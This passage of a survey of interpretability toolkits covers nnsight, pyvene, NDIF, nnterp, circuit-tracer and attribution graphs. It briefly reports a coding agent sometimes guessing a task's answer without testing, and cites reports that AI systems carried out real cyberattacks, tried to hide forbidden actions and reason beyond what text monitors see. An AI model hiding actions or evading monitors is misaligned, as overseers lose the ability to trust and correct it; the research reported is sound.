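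Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Using the same Claude model as HyVE, it identified the task equally often, 76.7% of the time. But it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases, so a correct explanation from an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent tested it. In 12 other cases it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

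Finally, they tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. It has ten components, whose roles the researchers had worked out with their own interventions. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions as correct and two as partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct, while Gemini had one correct and seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there, even when intervening on that component had little effect.

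## nnsight and pyvene: describing an intervention separately from the model

An experiment on a model's activations usually runs extra code between the steps of the model's own code, which ties the experiment to one implementation. For example, Hugging Face keeps GPT-2's layers under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's under `model.model.layers`, so a script written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens avoids this by giving every model the same hook points, but somebody has to adapt each architecture first.

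The researcher also needs hardware that can hold the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues note in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory. It has to run across several machines, and the experiment's code has to account for how the model is split between them.

Two Python libraries address these problems by separating the description of an intervention from the model that runs it. nnsight, from Northeastern University, lets users write ordinary PyTorch code and can send the experiment to a shared server. pyvene, from Stanford University, has users describe the intervention with a list of settings.

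### Setting three neurons to 10

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate nnsight by changing three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the model continues it with "lie". In slightly simplified form, the code is:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

`down_proj` is the last weight matrix of the layer's feed-forward block, so its inputs are the block's neurons. The second line sets three of these neurons to 10 at the last token, and the third saves the model's output.

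With plain PyTorch hooks, the user has to define a function that changes the neurons, attach it to the matrix, tokenize the prompt, run the model and remove the hook. That takes six lines, compared with three in nnsight. More importantly, the hook function has to run in the same program as the model, while nnsight can run the same three lines on another computer.

The example illustrates the software but isn't much evidence about what the neurons do. To test whether they have anything to do with falsehood, one would have to try other prompts, and also set three unrelated neurons to 10 to see whether any large disturbance has a similar effect.

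### The intervention graph

In the design the paper describes, nnsight records the lines inside the `with` block as an intervention graph, a diagram of values and the operations that connect them. Nothing is calculated until the block is complete, when nnsight runs the graph. PyTorch uses a graph of this kind to calculate gradients.

The model's own computation is also a graph, and two types of connection join it to the experiment's. A getter takes a value from the model and passes it to an operation in the experiment. A setter passes a value from the experiment back to an operation in the model. In the example, the steps are:

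1. A getter takes the input to `down_proj`.
2. The experiment selects the three neurons at the last token and replaces their values with 10.
3. A setter passes the changed input back to `down_proj`, and the model continues from there.
4. A second getter takes the model's output, and `save()` marks it for return to the user.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. For instance, an experiment can't use layer 10's output to calculate a new value for layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. The user would need a second run.

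Since the values don't exist yet while nnsight is recording, some mistakes could go unnoticed until the model runs. nnsight can catch many of them earlier with a PyTorch feature that works out the size and type of each array without calculating its contents.

The finished graph doesn't contain the model, so a researcher can save it to a file or send it elsewhere. Adding `remote=True` to the first line sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that keeps large models loaded and runs users' experiments on them.

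### Why a graph is safer to share than code

Anthropic's Garçon also ran models on a server, but it let researchers attach any code they liked. If several people shared one copy of a model, one person's code could overwrite a weight and change everyone else's results without their knowing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy, which is expensive for a large model.

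A graph contains only named operations and their inputs, so NDIF can check the operations against a list of permitted ones and reject a request that contains any others. NDIF also gives users no direct access to the model's parameters. To see what happens without a certain weight matrix, a user can replace the matrix's output with zeros in their own run, which leaves the matrix intact for other users.

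### pyvene's configurations

In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user specifies an intervention with a dictionary of settings, such as the layer, the component and the type of intervention. The library then adds the necessary hooks to the model. The table shows some of the available intervention types.

| Type | Effect on the activation | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Replaces it with a constant or a value from another run | Activation patching |
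| Addition | Adds a vector to it | Steering a model, or adding noise |
| Collect | Copies it and leaves it unchanged | Training classifiers |
| Rotated space | Replaces only the part along learned directions | Locating a variable |

To patch an activation in pyvene, the user provides a base prompt, such as "The capital of Spain is", and a source prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". The settings determine which activation pyvene copies from the source run into the base run, and can restrict the copying to a few coordinates of the activation vector.

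Because pyvene's settings are data rather than code, a user can save them and publish the modified model on Hugging Face's hub. This is convenient for standard interventions, but a user who needs a type that isn't built in must write it in Python. nnsight supports most PyTorch operations from the start, but the user has to write the method. pyvene can also run on top of nnsight.

pyvene can combine several interventions. Wu and colleagues took the vector for "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the vector for "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", both at layer 3 of GPT-2, and put them into a run on "The capital of Spain is". If GPT-2 combines the two, it should behave as if the prompt were "The language of Italy is". "Italian" was indeed among its five most probable next tokens. It would be stronger evidence if "Italian" ranked lower when they swapped only one of the vectors,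 a comparison they don't give.

The pyvene paper also repeats a well-known experiment by Meng and colleagues on where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". The experiment adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", then restores the original hidden state at one layer and position at a time to see where this recovers the answer. With 48 layers and seven positions, this takes 336 runs for the hidden states alone. The replication took about 20 lines of pyvene code and reproduced the original pattern, which has one important region in the early layers and another in the late ones.

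pyvene also differs from earlier libraries in how it handles recurrent networks, which call the same component once for every word. An ordinary hook would change the activation at every step, but pyvene counts the calls and intervenes only at the step the user chose.

### Causal abstraction

pyvene's developers built it partly for research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm that people can understand. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model first works out which country a prompt mentions and then looks up its capital. If a certain part of the hidden state represents the country, then copying that part from the Italy prompt into the Spain prompt should change the answer from "Madrid" to "Rome". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of prompts and calculate how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This score is called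 interchange intervention accuracy.

The country probably won't occupy a few coordinates by itself, because a network can represent it as a direction that involves all of them. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns the direction. For a single direction *r* of length 1, it changes the base vector *h_b* to

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+(r\cdot h_s-r\cdot h_b)\,r$$

where *h_s* is the vector from the source run. For example, let *r* = (0.6, 0.8), *h_b* = (2, 1) and *h_s* = (5, 0). The dot products with *r* are 2 for the base and 3 for the source, so the method adds 1 × *r* and gets (2.6, 1.8). This vector has the source's value along *r* and keeps the base's value in the direction at right angles to it.

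Training adjusts *r* to make the swap produce the desired answer as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting direction may work only on the training examples, so the meaningful test is its accuracy on new pairs.

Wu and colleagues compared DAS with an ordinary linear classifier on sentences like "Sarah walked because she", using Pythia-6.9B and 57 first names. They trained both methods at every layer and position. The classifier identified the gender with 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but swapping a single direction changed the pronoun at far fewer places. As with the earlier classifiers on recurrent networks, changing the information doesn't seem to affect the answer at most of the places where it is available. However, this test allowed only one direction at each place, so DAS could have missed a gender representation that needs several.

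### How fast the libraries are

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit each took to load a model and to run activation patching on 32 examples of the indirect object task, using a computer with four H100 GPUs. Baukit is David Bau's 2022 collection of tools for recording and editing activations on a local computer. Bau also co-wrote the nnsight paper. The table gives the times in seconds.

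| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Gemma-7B | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and nnsight took 6, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format. Patching this model took nearly the same time in all four libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its features. They named loading time as the only exception to the libraries' similar speeds, but TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to patch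 GPT-2 XL.

The difference in loading time matters little for most experiments because the user loads the model once and then runs it many times. The test also predates version 3 of TransformerLens, which no longer converts the weights by default.

### Running the experiment remotely

A second test compared NDIF with running nnsight on a computing cluster, using OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to the size of the model. With NDIF it was negligible because the model was already in memory. Sending the request and receiving the results added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was slower for small models and faster for those with about 3 billion parameters or more. On the public service, users may also have to wait in a queue, which can take longer than the experiment.

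The third comparison was with Petals, a system that divides a model's layers among volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary predictions, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals has to send the hidden states to the user's computer, where the user changes them and sends them back, while NDIF runs the experiment on the servers that host the model and returns only the results. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, Petals would have to send almost 2 million numbers each way, while NDIF would return 32 numbers if the user only wanted the logit differences.

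Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran both systems privately on the same type of hardware, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The advantage would be smaller on a faster connection.

A newer test found different relative speeds for the libraries because it involves generating a lot of text. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) presents a tool for collecting hidden states with vLLM, a fast system for running language models. On 1,000 prompts with a 30-billion-parameter model, the tool was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens and 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3, which was also using vLLM. A development version of nnsight matched it on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. vLLM-Lens's developers had optimized it on the cluster they used for the test, which they acknowledge may favour it.

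vLLM-Lens can also run very large models. It applied three lie-detection classifiers to 371 examples with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. The drawback is that it gives access only to the hidden states between layers, so anyone who wants to change a single head or neuron has to extend it or use another library.

### nnsight now runs the user's code directly

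nnsight has changed a good deal since the paper. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the project's main documentation page, the library no longer records each operation for later. It extracts the code inside the `with` block and runs it alongside the model. When the code asks for a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that layer, then continues with the real values.

Ordinary Python features now work as expected. For example, a user can write an `if` statement that changes layer 11 only when an activation in layer 0 exceeds a threshold. In the older design, the activation had no value yet when Python reached the `if`. vLLM-Lens's developers had found intervention graphs hard to debug, and error messages in the new version point to the relevant line of the user's code.

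The new design has its own pitfalls, and NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, written for coding agents, lists many of them. Code has to request activations in the order the model computes them. If it requests layer 5 and then layer 2, the run fails because the model has already passed layer 2. When a user patches from one prompt to another in a single run, the code for the two prompts must also be explicitly synchronized. Otherwise, the second piece of code may try to use a value that the first hasn't saved yet.

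The guide also explains how to combine several runs in one remote request. A researcher can record a hidden state for "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", copy it into a run on "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of", and wait in the queue only once.

The change also affects the paper's safety argument. A server can check a graph by comparing each operation with a list, but Python code can do far more, so the server needs other ways to restrict it.

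### Models and access on NDIF

NDIF offers several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models, and users can register for a free key. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and NDIF splits its weights across several GPUs (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., project page). In autumn 2025, NDIF invited researchers to try a wider range of models and announced plans to let users load any model from Hugging Face (NDIF, 2025).

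The service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computing time to researchers and students who have a US affiliation or collaborator. Others can install the software on their own hardware. NDIF also has a web application, Workbench, for people who don't want to write code.

### nnterp: the same names for every model

nnsight can run almost any PyTorch model, but it keeps each model's original names, so experiments still need changes to work on another architecture. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, addressed this with a small library that gives the main components standard names. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the same layer's output in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Dumas reports that this works for more than 50 model variants.

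The library also guards against changes in Hugging Face's code. Until version 4.54 of the Transformers library, a Llama layer returned a tuple, a list-like object whose first item was the array of hidden states for all the prompts. Since then, it has returned the array directly, so `output[0]` now selects only the first prompt's hidden states instead of the whole array. A script that changes `output[0]` can therefore run without an error but affect only the first prompt.

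nnterp tests each model when it loads. It checks that the outputs have the expected sizes, that attention weights add up to 1 if the user has enabled them, and that interventions affect the output. These tests caught the change on the day it appeared. Dumas warns that they can't rule out subtler errors. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because it depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code, and it requires a slower way of computing attention.

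TransformerLens took a similar approach in 2026 with TransformerBridge. NDIF has since adopted nnterp, and a 2026 abstract titled *NDIF* lists it as one of the project's three core tools.

### TDHook: combining interventions and saliency

nnsight provides access to activations but leaves users to write most methods themselves. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, combined a similar system of getters and setters with more than 25 ready-made methods, including saliency maps and classifiers for hidden states. TDHook works with any PyTorch model, and Poupart designed it especially for models with several inputs or outputs, such as those that caption images or learn to play games.

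TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at calculating integrated gradients for several outputs at once. Captum, which computes the gradient for one number at a time, used memory more efficiently. Poupart also compares the features of seven libraries but says the selection highlights TDHook's strengths. The comparison lists TransformerLens as having no general way to read and set activations, although its hooks can do both at any of its hook points.

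### Closed models

All these libraries need a model whose weights somebody can load. That excludes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose commercial services return text but don't let users see or change activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of their system. They encourage companies to offer the same kind of access, which they argue is possible without releasing the weights.

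This would be harder than hosting an open model, because someone who can set and read any activation can work out the weights. If a user sets one neuron to 1 and all the others in its layer to 0, the output of the next matrix is the column of weights for that neuron. Repeating this for all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B would reveal the whole matrix. A company would therefore have to limit which activations people can set and read, even if it ran only approved operations. This would rule out some experiments that work on open models.

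## circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia: drawing the steps between input and output

TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene return arrays of numbers, and users write their own code to plot them. Visual interfaces returned in 2025, this time to display attribution graphs. An attribution graph connects the words of a prompt to features, those features to later ones, and the last features to the predicted word, whereas BertViz connects words to words through a single attention head. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, described how to build and display these graphs. Two months later, the open-source library circuit-tracer made the method available for open models.

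### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons had seemed a poor choice for a diagram of the steps between input and output because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

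A sparse dictionary is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a vector *h* from the model, computes a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and builds an output vector from them:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function *f* sets negative values (and in some versions small positive ones) to zero. Each active feature then adds its own fixed vector, a column of *W_dec*, in proportion to its activation. Training rewards an accurate output and limits how many features can be active at once. The list of features is often at least 32 times as long as *h*, according to the *circuit-tracer* paper (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, 32 times would be about 24,600 features.

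A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, so it describes what the model's vector contains at one point. A transcoder is trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features can replace the block's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in its own layer and all later layers.

SAELens, by Joseph Bloom and others, is one of several open-source libraries for training dictionaries. According to a Neuronpedia update, SAELens now includes a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features, so developers can check whether a dictionary recovers features they know are present.

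### A page for every feature

Johnny Lin's website Neuronpedia (2023) gives each feature its own page. The page shows passages from a large collection of text that was run through the model. These passages come from different bands of activation strength, and the tokens that activated the feature are highlighted. The page also shows the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A language model suggests a label for the feature.

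Hanna and colleagues give the example of a Gemma-2 2B feature that activates most strongly at the ends of plural subjects. It appears in a graph for "The keys on the cabinet", almost the same phrase that Alammar used in Ecco. The graph shows which features may have raised the score of the plural verb, which Ecco's rankings do not.

### Building an attribution graph

A graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

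1. Replace every feed-forward block with transcoder features.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original block's, and fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization at their values from the original run.
3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.
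5. Group features that play similar roles into "supernodes".
6. Change some features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

After step 2, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The effects of features on each other are now linear, so each connection has a simple value:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a_s* is the activation of the earlier feature, and *w* is the total weight of all the direct routes from it to the later feature, including those through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "state" feature also contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes −0.4, the "Texas" feature receives 2.2 in total and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

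Pruning also has to take account of indirect effects. In this example, "Dallas" provides two-thirds of the input to "Texas" (2 of the 3 units, ignoring signs). If "Texas" provides 30% of the input to the answer "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" on the answer through this path is two-thirds of 30%, or 20%. The algorithm adds up these products over all paths. By default, it keeps the features that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them by hand.

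### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorized the connection between Dallas and Austin.

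The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The shorter route bypasses the "Texas" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. They also ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing because an arbitrary disturbance could easily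 have broken the answer but would be unlikely to produce the inserted state's capital.

Changes in the features themselves are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, so direct effects within those layers must agree with the graph. They therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important check.

The same study includes an example of planning. Haiku had to write a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written the next line. When the researchers replaced these features with one for "green", the last word was affected only if they made the change at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

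### How often the graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Texas result is therefore good evidence about this prompt, but it doesn't show how often Haiku reasons this way.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely transcoders reproduce the models they are trained on. In a small 18-layer research model, they replaced the feed-forward blocks with 10 million cross-layer features and left out the error terms. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The average reconstruction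 error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, whose dictionary had 30 million features.

They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. However, one layer after a change, the replacement model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's. The errors compounded from layer to layer, so claims about short paths are safer than claims about long ones.

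The addition problem 36 + 59 shows how coarse the agreement can be. Haiku seems to use separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

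### The circuit-tracer library

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer in Anthropic's Fellows program, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, added it to the website. When Anthropic released the library in May 2025, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presented results on two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists ready-made transcoders for more:

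| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 2B |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | – |
| GPT-OSS | – | 20B |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | – |

Most users depend on this list because training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours.

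With a few lines of code, users can load a model in the library, create a graph and open it in a browser. The interface has four panes: the whole graph, the selected node's strongest connections, that node's text examples, and the circuit the user is assembling. Users can also build graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code. To intervene on a feature, they specify its layer, position, number and new value.

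By default, circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens' older HookedTransformer class. The alternative is nnsight, which supports more models but is slower and still experimental here.

Hanna and colleagues replicated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a different model with a separately trained dictionary, and again found features for Texas. They multiplied these features' activations by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, while "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. The next most likely token was "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities. Because the interventions were strong, the size of the change doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the Texas step. Ameisen and colleagues often needed interventions this strong too, and suspect that the features capture only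 part of each mechanism.

Neuronpedia reports that other groups have built their own versions, including an open library from EleutherAI and an internal one at the interpretability company Goodfire, and that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. Researchers have also applied the method to new questions and types of model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study planning across model sizes, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for a version of Gemma-3 that also takes images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted the graphs to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

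### Errors without an explanation

An error term affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so a path traced back to one stops there. For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the input to the graph's important nodes came from sources other than errors. The replacement score, which counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Per-layer transcoder features form longer chains, and any link can be missing.

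Errors can also hide a whole mechanism. In one test, a user asks for a program that searches for passwords, writing the request in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. The graph does make this gap visible, whereas an attention drawing doesn't show what it leaves out. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but with diminishing returns. Dictionaries probably work worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

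### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention weights makes the calculation linear, but then the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Nanda's simple test for induction heads in TransformerLens reveals more about this behaviour, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a step backwards in such cases.

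Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Haiku picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but not to the model's stored information that the war ended in 1945.

Researchers have since tried to fill this gap. An attention score is a dot product, so they can divide it among pairs of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's. This gets complicated quickly, because if each token has 100 active features, a single score has 10,000 pairs.

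Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Circuits Updates* on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when a preceding statement suggested that the user intended harm. Harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and reduced attention to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This result supports the explanation, which a graph with fixed attention would not have shown, although Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

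Neuronpedia now also offers graphs that cover attention, using methods from the research group OpenMOSS. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), a researcher who writes as nuppal replaces all of GPT-2's main components with transcoders. One kind reproduces the queries and keys, another the values, and a third the feed-forward blocks.

### Labels and groups

Researchers label the features in a graph by interpreting text examples, which can mislead them, as the interpretability illusion study showed for BERT. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for addition, because they could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels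 to be less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

Features can also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so a feature that seems to be for saying "during" covers only some of the contexts. Grouping features into supernodes addresses this, but the choice of groups is subjective. Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before running the interventions, which reduced the risk of fitting them to the results.

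Newer methods automate this work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph by what drives them and what they affect, then has a language model describe both for each group. It addresses part of the objection by starting from measured effects instead of text examples alone. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) proposes another approach.

### Does the method need a dictionary?

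Two dictionaries for the same model can produce different graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer dictionary contained a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, which the cross-layer dictionary merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If the model uses that chain, the simpler graph is less faithful.

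Ameisen and colleagues also tried plain neurons and found them less interpretable than transcoder features on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. They traced circuits without training a dictionary. According to *ADAG*, their circuit for the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was very similar to Anthropic's, with the model first retrieving the state and then its capital. This makes it much less likely that the Texas step is an artifact of transcoders.

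The case for neurons grew in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and could study networks directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, re-examined three objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the author.

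Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts. They interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so their results partly depend on how accurate that lens is. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

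A graph built from neurons can be large even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Researchers would therefore still need ways to prune and group the neurons.

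### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the aim that led to attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

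Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude and other systems have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are making better progress with tools that translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

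Attribution graphs are poorly suited to monitoring because they take a long time to interpret and have given satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts. They could still help researchers investigate a single incident, where they can spend days on one prompt and test their explanation with interventions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

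Besides dictionaries and attribution graphs, Neuronpedia now has a section for feed-forward neurons. It also hosts a demonstration of an improved Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. In their tests, the improved lens found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

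## What the toolkits led researchers to study

The table compares the eight cases.

| Toolkit | What it shows | Can users change internals? | Models | Interface | Intended user | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Attention weights | No | Most Hugging Face transformers | Notebook | Researchers | Show attention at several scales |
| exBERT | Attention, and similar words from a corpus | No, only mask words | Hugging Face transformers | Browser | Researchers | Form and refine hypotheses quickly |
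| AllenNLP Interpret, Captum | Scores for input words | Mostly inputs only | AllenNLP models; any PyTorch model | Code, with browser demos | Developers and researchers | Make the same methods work on many models |
| LIT | Predictions, errors, saliency, attention | No, only edit inputs | Any model with a `predict()` function | Browser | Developers and researchers | Explain predictions, find weaknesses, test edited inputs |
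| Ecco | Word rankings by layer, groups of neurons | No | Some Hugging Face models | Notebook | Researchers | Show what happens between input and output |
| TransformerLens | Any activation with a hook point | Yes | More than 50 architecture families | Code | Researchers | Recover the algorithms a model has learned |
| nnsight, pyvene | Almost any activation | Yes | Almost any PyTorch model | Code | Researchers | Study very large models; understand and improve models through interventions |
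| circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia | Graphs of features | Yes | Models with trained dictionaries | Browser or code | Researchers | Trace the steps behind a prediction |

### Debugging a prediction or reverse-engineering a model

AllenNLP Interpret, Captum and LIT mainly help people find out why a model gave a particular answer, often so they can fix it. A developer whose classifier misreads a film review can find the responsible word and change it without knowing anything about the model's intermediate layers. TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene are for people who want to know how a model does something in general. For example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, even though it already gets this right more than 99% of the time.

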